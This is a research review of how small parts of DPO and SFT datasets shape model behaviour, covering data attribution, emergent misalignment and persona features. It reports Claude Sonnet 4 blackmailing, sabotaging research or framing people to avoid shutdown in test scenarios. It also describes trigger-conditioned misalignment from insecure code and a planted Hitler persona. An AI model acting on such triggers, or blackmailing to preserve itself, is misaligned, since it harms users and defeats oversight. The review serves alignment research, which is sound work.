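Xiao and Aranguri's paper presents this behaviour as a discovery made by clustering. They computed the cosine similarity between behaviour changes on random user prompts and random training pairs, then grouped similar rows and columns of the resulting matrix. One group contained harmful prompts that the model had started to answer, along with training pairs in which the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. But in the blog version, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, they explain that they first noticed the behaviour because of the specific format of some user prompts, and they don't claim that clustering alone would have found it.

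To trace the behaviour, the researchers had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that drew a harmful answer only from the DPO model and only with an added instruction. They used the average of the 150 activation differences as the behaviour's direction. Adding this vector to the SFT model's activations raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% on requests with an added instruction but hardly changed it on plain requests, which suggests that the vector captured the specific behaviour.

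Xiao and Aranguri then ranked all 378,341 pairs by their cosine similarity to this vector. The highest-ranked pairs mostly contained harmful requests, often with detailed instructions on tone or format, where the chosen answer complied and the rejected answer refused. In one high-scoring pair, the prompt asks for a medieval British insult aimed at "tobi". The chosen answer compares him to a turnip, and the rejected one is "I can't assist with that." Xiao and Aranguri regard pairs like this as mislabelled. That is reasonable if the model is meant to refuse such requests, but the insult is fairly harmless, and a judge grading for helpfulness could well prefer it to a refusal.

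### Removing the pairs or switching their labels

To test whether the top-ranked pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri removed them and repeated DPO from the SFT model. In other runs, they kept the pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They compared their ranking with rankings from LESS and from a judge model that scored how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one, and with random selection. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, which was 7.63% without any intervention.

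| How pairs were ranked | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Judge model | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

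Removing the 30,000 pairs that scored highest on activation differences cut the harmful rate by 63%, while removing 30,000 random pairs made little difference. Removing only the 3,000 pairs that the judge model or LESS ranked highest, 0.8% of the data, roughly halved the harmful rate.

The best ranking is less certain. The three random removals should have had almost no effect, yet their results ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%, so differences of about a percentage point between methods could be due to chance. The paper's confidence intervals can't rule this out because they don't include variation between training runs. They also seem too narrow. The interval for the original model is ±0.36 points, but with 12,000 responses, sampling noise alone would give about ±0.48.

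Removing 30,000 pairs with LESS worked less well than removing 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient similarity becomes noisy further down the ranking, while activation differences still capture the meaning of the answers. The result could also be chance variation in a single training run.

Switching 30,000 labels worked best, but some of the benefit did not depend on the ranking, since switching random labels also cut the harmful rate by 35%, to 4.96%. Wrong labels on 8% of the pairs probably weaken much of what DPO teaches, including the harmful behaviour. Consistent with this, mathematics scores on GSM8K fell from 72.5% to 68.2% after the targeted switch and to 68.5% after the random one. Removing pairs did not cause a similar drop.

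Both interventions may also have made the model refuse more safe requests. The rate of unnecessary refusals on XSTest rose from 6.8% to 9.2% after the targeted removal and to 11.2% after the targeted switch. Random removal and random switching raised it to 8.8% and 10.8%, so most of this increase doesn't depend on which pairs changed. The original DPO training had reduced unnecessary refusals from 14.4% to 6.8%, so the same data made the model more willing to answer safe requests as well as harmful ones.

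Activation differences were the cheapest way to rank the whole dataset, at about $30 compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge model. These figures can make the advantage look larger than it is, because they leave out the cost of building the behaviour vector. For each of 8,000 candidate requests, Xiao and Aranguri generated 100 responses from each of two models with the added instruction and another 100 from each without it, 3.2 million in total. A judge model rated these too, so building the vector took about four times as many ratings as ranking the dataset with a judge. LESS also has this cost because it used the same 150 prompts, but the judge baseline doesn't.

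The researchers also removed every pair that included an answer from any of the four source models most over-represented among the top-ranked pairs. When they ranked the pairs with a variant of the activation score that compares each pair with the 150 vectors separately, this brought the harmful rate down to 1.17%, the lowest in the study. But the four models had written the chosen answer in about a quarter of all pairs, so this intervention removed far more data than the others. Without a run that drops four other models, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from choosing these four.

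### Were the responsible pairs hard?

Xiao and Aranguri used the activation score to choose the 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, by the direction in which their answers differ rather than by hardness. They don't report the margins or pair weights. Their experiment is good evidence that a minority of pairs can cause much of a behaviour on new prompts, but it doesn't show that those pairs were hard.

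Some of the top-ranked pairs may have been hard examples. The lowest-ranked pairs mostly show the reverse pattern, in which the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies. If the two groups contain similar requests, they train the model in opposite directions, and at least some pairs on the losing side should keep large weights. However, on the ten prompts that Xiao and Aranguri tracked, the behaviour emerged gradually over the training run. If it depended on hard pairs dominating the weights, we might expect most of the change to come late. Measuring the margins of the top-ranked pairs at several checkpoints would help show whether they were hard, and would take fairly little compute.

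### Behaviours that filtering did not remove

In a 2026 post, Rosser and Lee tried to trace behaviours to SFT data for OLMo 3 and mostly failed. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, politically liberal answers, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

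For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the examples in several ways, using a judge model, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activations), activation differences, and EKFAC, an approximation to influence functions. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after random removal. For most behaviours, the targeted removals worked no better than the random ones. Only about 50 examples (0.2%) mentioned both feelings or concerns and the word "valid", yet removing the 2,500 highest-ranked examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

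A ranking can fail because it misses the responsible examples. The judge may have missed them because its instructions emphasised compliance, deference and lack of scepticism, which have little to do with bold text. But Rosser and Lee also stripped every bold marker from the training data, which requires no ranking, and the share of answers with bold text did not fall.

Refusal was the main exception. Removing the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced it. Training only on coding problems produced the other behaviours to some degree but did not increase refusals. When Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding data, refusals returned.

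To check their methods, the researchers deliberately created a behaviour with a known source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data also gives harmful answers on unrelated topics. The researchers then used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

| Ranking method | Risky finance examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
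|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EKFAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly worked in this test. EKFAC did little better than random, even though it removed more of the harmful examples than activation differences did, so it also matters which harmful examples remain. This test was much easier than the real task because half of the training examples carried the planted behaviour, whereas a phrase about valid feelings appears in about one example in 500.

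Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. SFT may teach these behaviours through faint signals spread across nearly all the examples, so there would be no small group to remove. Or the behaviours may already exist in the model as part of an assistant persona that almost any assistant-style data can bring out. They lean towards the second explanation for OLMo 3.

The experiments were small, which limits what their failures show. Training used 1% of the original SFT data and updated only a set of added matrices (a method called LoRA), not the whole model. The resulting model gave a usable answer 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released OLMo 3, so its behaviour scores partly measure whether it answers at all. In one run, removing the probe's top examples seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had learned less of everything. With only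 100 test questions per behaviour, a modest advantage over random removal would also be easy to miss.

The results for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 conflict less than they seem to, because both groups traced whether a model refuses or complies back to training data. Refusals may be easier to trace because most other data, such as coding problems, contain none. Preference pairs may also help, because a pair with one refusal and one compliant answer isolates the difference between them, whereas an SFT example teaches the model everything in the answer at once.

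### Predicting the lesson before training

Attribution normally starts after training, when someone has noticed a behaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead try to predict what a preference dataset will teach before anyone trains on it. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as refusals or religious texts.

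The method groups features that tend to appear together, and groups pairs whose answers involve similar concepts. For each pair, a feature counts as +1 if only the chosen answer shows it, −1 if only the rejected answer does, and 0 otherwise. The average over a group of features is the pair's lean towards that concept. The prediction for a group of pairs is

average lean inside the group − average lean in the rest of the data

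Suppose a group contains 1,000 pairs about dangerous requests. Refusal features appear only in the rejected answer in 600 pairs, only in the chosen answer in 200, and in both or neither in the remaining 200. The average lean is then (200 − 600) / 1,000 = −0.4. If the average lean is zero in the rest of the data, the method predicts that training will make the model refuse dangerous requests less often.

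Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 built for OLMo 3. They compared the predictions with how the features in the model's answers changed after DPO. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in those changes (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicts how answers to particular kinds of prompt will change, had an R² of 0.58.

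The method doesn't use margins or pair weights, so a hard pair counts no more than an easy one. If a plain count predicts most of the change, DPO's extra weight on hard pairs may not matter much for these broad shifts in style and content, or hard and easy pairs may happen to favour the same features. The counts resemble the first step of DPO, when every pair still has the same weight. But the test used prompts from Dolci itself, so the 0.9 doesn't measure how well the method predicts behaviour on other prompts.

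Goodfire's post on the same research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives only the higher figure. Yet several of its most surprising examples come from the weaker version of the method. After DPO, the model praised users for nonsensical physics questions and invented web links when asked about sensitive topics. It also enthusiastically wrote fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. Few people would have thought to test for that, so the method can help find problems even when its predictions are only moderately accurate. Goodfire is building the method into its own product, which gives the company a reason to present the results favourably.

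The method also found pairs in Dolci that favour complying with unsafe requests, often because the request is framed as fiction. In tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, DPO made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, as it had with OLMo 2, and fewer harmless ones. The best remedy was reward shaping, which lowers an answer's reward in proportion to how strongly the answer shows an unwanted concept. It restored refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently while keeping much of the gain in general ability. Filtering was less consistent. Ai2 (2026) claims only that Goodfire traced part of the loss of safety to particular pairs, which seems fair.

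Behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt were harder to remove. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of them, including the invented links and the praise for physics questions, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. For the fan fiction, they removed the relevant pairs they found by keyword search, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They later found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data.

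## How the rest of the data and earlier training shape what a small set teaches

The effect of any small group of pairs depends on the rest of the dataset and on what the model learned earlier, as the fan fiction in Dolci suggests.

### Shares, copies and contradictions

Pan and colleagues derive a formula that shows how the make-up of a dataset affects the result. For a given prompt x, let w(y|x) be the share of chosen answers that are y, and l(y|x) the share of rejected answers that are y. If each pair combines a chosen and a rejected answer at random, the model that minimizes the DPO loss gives each answer a probability proportional to

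q(y|x) · [w(y|x) / l(y|x)]^(1/β)

where q is the reference model. An answer gains probability if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones.

Suppose plain answers make up 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones, with the rest cheerful. The ratio of chosen share to rejected share is 1.5 for plain answers and 0.67 for cheerful ones, so training to the minimum of the loss multiplies the odds of a plain answer by 2.25^(1/β). If the reference model gives plain and cheerful answers equally often, a beta of 1 raises the share of plain answers to 69%. A beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 3,300, so even this modest imbalance would make nearly every answer plain. A run of one epoch may stop far short of the minimum, however.

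In this example, 36% of the pairs prefer a plain answer to a cheerful one and 16% prefer the reverse, so the two groups partly cancel. They would cancel less if the model could distinguish their contexts. For example, if plain answers are preferred for coding prompts and cheerful ones for birthday messages, the model can learn both preferences.

Near-copies add to a group's effect, but with diminishing returns. Suppose k pairs have the same gradient difference, of length 1, and it doesn't overlap with any other pair's. Under plain gradient descent on the summed loss, with very small steps, their shared margin m follows

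m + e^m = 1 + k·t

where t is the sum of the learning rates so far. At t = 0.5, a single pair has a margin of 0.24 and ten copies have a margin of 1.5, about six times as much. At t = 10, the margins are 2.2 and 4.6, so ten copies have only about twice the effect of one. Like importance weights, copies matter most in short runs. They also make a pair easy sooner, whereas the same pair without copies could stay hard throughout the run.

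### The quality of the chosen answers

A dataset may also lack good answers altogether. Pan and colleagues state a theorem that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the data. This can't be literally true of a language model, because its answers share parameters and their probabilities must add up to one. But no term in the loss directly rewards the missing answer, so its probability can rise only through overlap with other answers or when competing answers lose probability.

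One study tested the effect of answer quality by training an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO. A reward model ranked five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. In one set of runs, the rejected answer was always the worst and the quality of the chosen answer varied. In the other, the chosen answer was always the best and the quality of the rejected answer varied. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The model scored 12.7% before DPO.

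| Quality of the varied answer | Chosen answer varied | Rejected answer varied |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | not tested | 36.5% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Best | 36.5% | not tested |

Better chosen answers raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while the choice of rejected answer made a difference of at most 2.9 points. Because better chosen answers also widen the score gap when the rejected answer stays the same, the researchers tested the effects of answer quality and gap size separately. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical.

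The advantage was much smaller on other tests. Mathematics scores on GSM8K differed by about two points across all the UltraFeedback runs in the table. In similar runs on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, every version of DPO lowered the model's score for following precise instructions. The score fell less with the best chosen answers than with poor ones.

The formula for the best possible model doesn't explain why chosen answers should matter more, because w and l have the same exponent. Pan and colleagues argue that two sets of rejected answers may differ only among answers that are rare in the chosen set. The ratio w/l is then small for those answers with either set, so swapping one set for the other changes little. This is plausible when the rejected answers are all clearly bad in different ways, but less so when they resemble the chosen ones.

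SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers alone reached a win rate of 35.8%, close to the best DPO result in the table. SFT uses no rejected answers or pair weights, so most of the improvement on this benchmark did not require DPO's emphasis on hard pairs.

### When rejected answers matter

Rejected answers can still make a noticeable difference. Cai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to write code, keeping the prompts and chosen answers fixed. The rejected answers, which all failed at least one test, came from either the original Qwen model or a one-billion-parameter Llama model. As the Llama model's share of the rejected answers rose from 0% to 100%, the trained model's score rose from 59.7% to 63.3%.

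Some of the benefit did not depend on the particular mistakes in the rejected answers. When Cai and colleagues moved those answers to the wrong prompts and shuffled their code, the answers still helped more than random gibberish. A pair can therefore teach something general about the task even if its two answers no longer address the same problem.

The gain of 3.6 points is similar in size to the differences Pan and colleagues found when they varied rejected answers, but the two studies' results seem to conflict on how useful a model's own answers are for training it. Pan and colleagues found that using the model's own answers as the rejected answers in 10% of the data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. A 20% share added nothing further. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, a model's own wrong answers were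 less useful than those of smaller models. Cai and colleagues suggest that a trained coding model's wrong answers are often nearly correct, so they differ little from the correct answer. Chat answers may not have this problem, but neither study tested that.

### Three million tokens of advice

Some small datasets have changed behaviour far outside their own subject. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes one. Its main experiments used supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

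Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it acted as an agent and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. It misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then tried several kinds of training data.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
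| Scenarios like the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewriting step | not stated | 19% |

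The "difficult advice" set matched a set 28 times its size, even though it looked much less like the test. Its conversations are difficult because the user faces an ethical dilemma, not because the margin is small. Kutasov and colleagues do not report whether the answers were easy or hard for the model to predict.

The content of the answers mattered more than the subject of the prompts. In the final step, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, training on the advice hardly reduced misbehaviour. As in Pan and colleagues' experiments, improving the answers made a large difference even when the prompts stayed the same.

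Claude Sonnet 4 could already write such answers when given the constitution and the right instructions. Training on them therefore seems to have made a way of reasoning that was already available more common, even when nobody asked for it. The advice set also gave the best overall result on a broader automated test of misbehaviour, so it is less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise the three scenarios. However, both the models and the tests were Anthropic's own.

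### The same cheese, two lessons

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues show how earlier training can change what a model learns from a fixed dataset. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they train the model on synthetic documents about the principles it is supposed to follow.

Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained on different documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a general liking for affordable things, and the other attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both models then went through supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations about cheese. The first model came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The effect was weaker without the cheese conversations, and the results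 held over four training runs.

Under the one-step formula, this could happen because earlier training can change how much the gradients of two answers overlap. After training on the claim that cream cheese is good because it is cheap, a model may represent cream cheese and a bus ticket more similarly. Li and colleagues did not measure gradients, so this explanation is untested.

The method also reduced misbehaviour in agents. Training on the documents before SFT lowered the rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen 2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen 3 32B. SFT alone, on answers that included written-out reasoning, lowered it to 48% and 14%. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data for a similar result, though this comparison used a single training run. That figure also leaves out the 41 million tokens of documents, which produced much of the improvement before fine-tuning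 began.

### How little bad advice is enough

Research on emergent misalignment gives the clearest evidence of how much a small set can change a model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave harmful answers to about 45% of a varied set of questions, most of them unrelated to careers.

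Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, produced slightly more misbehaviour than training on the full set. The rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% was selected. When the researchers repeated the most influential 1%, about 60 examples, to keep the number of training steps the same, it produced most of the full effect.

But removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered the rate only from 45% to about 40%. Many different subsets can teach the same behaviour, so a small set can be sufficient without being necessary. Training only on a small set therefore cannot show that the set caused the behaviour in the full run.

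Paulo and colleagues also found that an example's loss was a poor predictor of its influence. Among SFT results, this is the closest to a test of whether hard examples matter most. Influence also depended on the model. For career and educational advice, some models' influence scores were negatively correlated with each other, whereas repeated runs of one model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

### Mixing in good data, or adding it afterwards

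In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues used SFT to train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with varying shares of code that had undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the models general questions, with or without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with the formatting instruction | GPT-4.1, with the formatting instruction |
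|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the instruction, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. The good examples had confined the misbehaviour to prompts that resembled the bad examples. Some misbehaviour remained even when only 5% of the data was insecure code, and raising the share from 20% to 90% made little further difference for GPT-4o.

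Small differences in context can separate a model's good behavior from its bad behavior. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spreads more to prompts that share a task with the training data than to prompts that share its subject.

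The order of training also mattered. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4o on roughly 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then on harmless examples. About 200 of the harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment on their tests.

Those tests did not use prompts that resembled the insecure code. When Dubiński and colleagues used such prompts, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned after training on 10,000 good examples. The rate was zero for the untrained model and 22.3% for GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code. Good examples were therefore much more effective after the bad ones than mixed with them, although the two experiments also used different numbers of examples.

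### Selecting a behaviour the model already has

A few hundred examples are unlikely to teach a model everything it needs to behave like a villain. More likely, the model already learned to imitate villains from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning raises the chance that it will do so.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this with a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and linked them to stories about villains and domination in pretraining text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona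 Subspace* (2026) adds further evidence by identifying the relevant directions before any misaligned fine-tuning.

In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 prompts all asked for the same unusual answer format. After SFT, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of cases when a prompt asked for that format, and it gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. The 90 examples only had to indicate which character was speaking, because earlier training had already taught the model who Hitler was and what he believed.

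A few pairs can select an existing behaviour without dominating the gradient, and they don't have to be hard to do so. Suppose 100 pairs have equal weights and gradients of equal length. For 95 of them, the inner product with the gradient of some unseen harmful answer is 0.01, and for the other 5 it is 0.3. Those 5 pairs have 5% of the total weight but cause 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.95), or 61%, of the increase in that answer's log-probability. If a persona links many harmful answers, the same 5 pairs can have a large effect on all of them.

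However, misbehaviour after fine-tuning doesn't always point to a harmful persona. *Position*, a 2026 critique of research in this area, reports a control in which models fine-tuned on harmless datasets about aesthetic and scatological tastes gave misaligned answers in 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent responses. A rate of a few percent may come from a general weakening of earlier safety training. Such weakening can't explain rates of 40% or 60%, but it matters for studies that report much smaller effects.

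### What happens with a preference loss

Most of these results come from SFT and may not carry over to preference training. Puri and Prakash made the most direct comparison in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026). They built 1,000 pairs in which the chosen answer gave harmful medical advice and the rejected one gave sound advice, and a second set of 1,000 about finance. They trained reward models on these pairs and also trained ordinary language models with either SFT or DPO.

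The reward models changed the most. Before training, one based on Llama 3.1 8B never scored the harmful answer higher in the test pairs. After training, it did so in 86% to 97% of pairs from subjects outside its training data, though the figures were only 17% and 37% on a separate set of open-ended questions. So a small set of pairs can have wide effects under a preference loss, at least on a model's scores.

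These pairs were also extremely hard for the reward model at the start. Before training, it scored sound answers in the test pairs about 37 points higher than harmful ones. If the training pairs were similar, nearly every pair began with a weight close to 1. A control model trained to give politer medical answers higher scores shows how much of the change came from narrow training itself. Its average gap between sound and harmful answers fell from 37 points to 3, but it still scored the sound answer higher in about 90% of pairs.

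DPO had much less effect than SFT on what the language models wrote. SFT on the harmful answers led to misaligned responses in 1.2% to 8% of cases, while DPO led to none in 800, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. But DPO changed how Llama ranked the test answers more than SFT did. The share of pairs in which the harmful answer was more probable per token rose from 25% to between 54% and 56% after SFT, and to between 67% and 71% after DPO.

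A harmful answer can become more likely than a sound one while both remain much less likely than what the model would normally write, which may explain the gap between ranking and writing. This explanation is more plausible because the answers in the training pairs came from another model. Puri and Prakash used only 1,000 pairs at a time, so longer training or a different beta might still change the model's own answers. The choice of loss also seems to matter. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that DPO was relatively weak at undoing safety training but was the most effective method for restoring it, though this somewhat reduced general ability.

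None of these studies used a preference loss to test the effect of ethical advice, the two lessons from the cheese data, the different shares of insecure code or the repair with 200 examples. The finding that a 5% share of bad advice can be enough also comes only from SFT. Kutasov and colleagues report that their prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning, but give no figures.

Their advice data would suit such a test. Each rewritten answer could be the chosen one and its first draft the rejected one. Both might recommend the same action, so much of their gradients could cancel, leaving mainly the difference in reasoning. A judge might rate the two answers similarly, and a filter that keeps only clear preferences would then discard the pair. Comparing a model trained on these pairs with one trained on the rewritten answers alone would show whether the contrast adds anything. Recording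 the margins would also show whether the useful pairs were ever hard.
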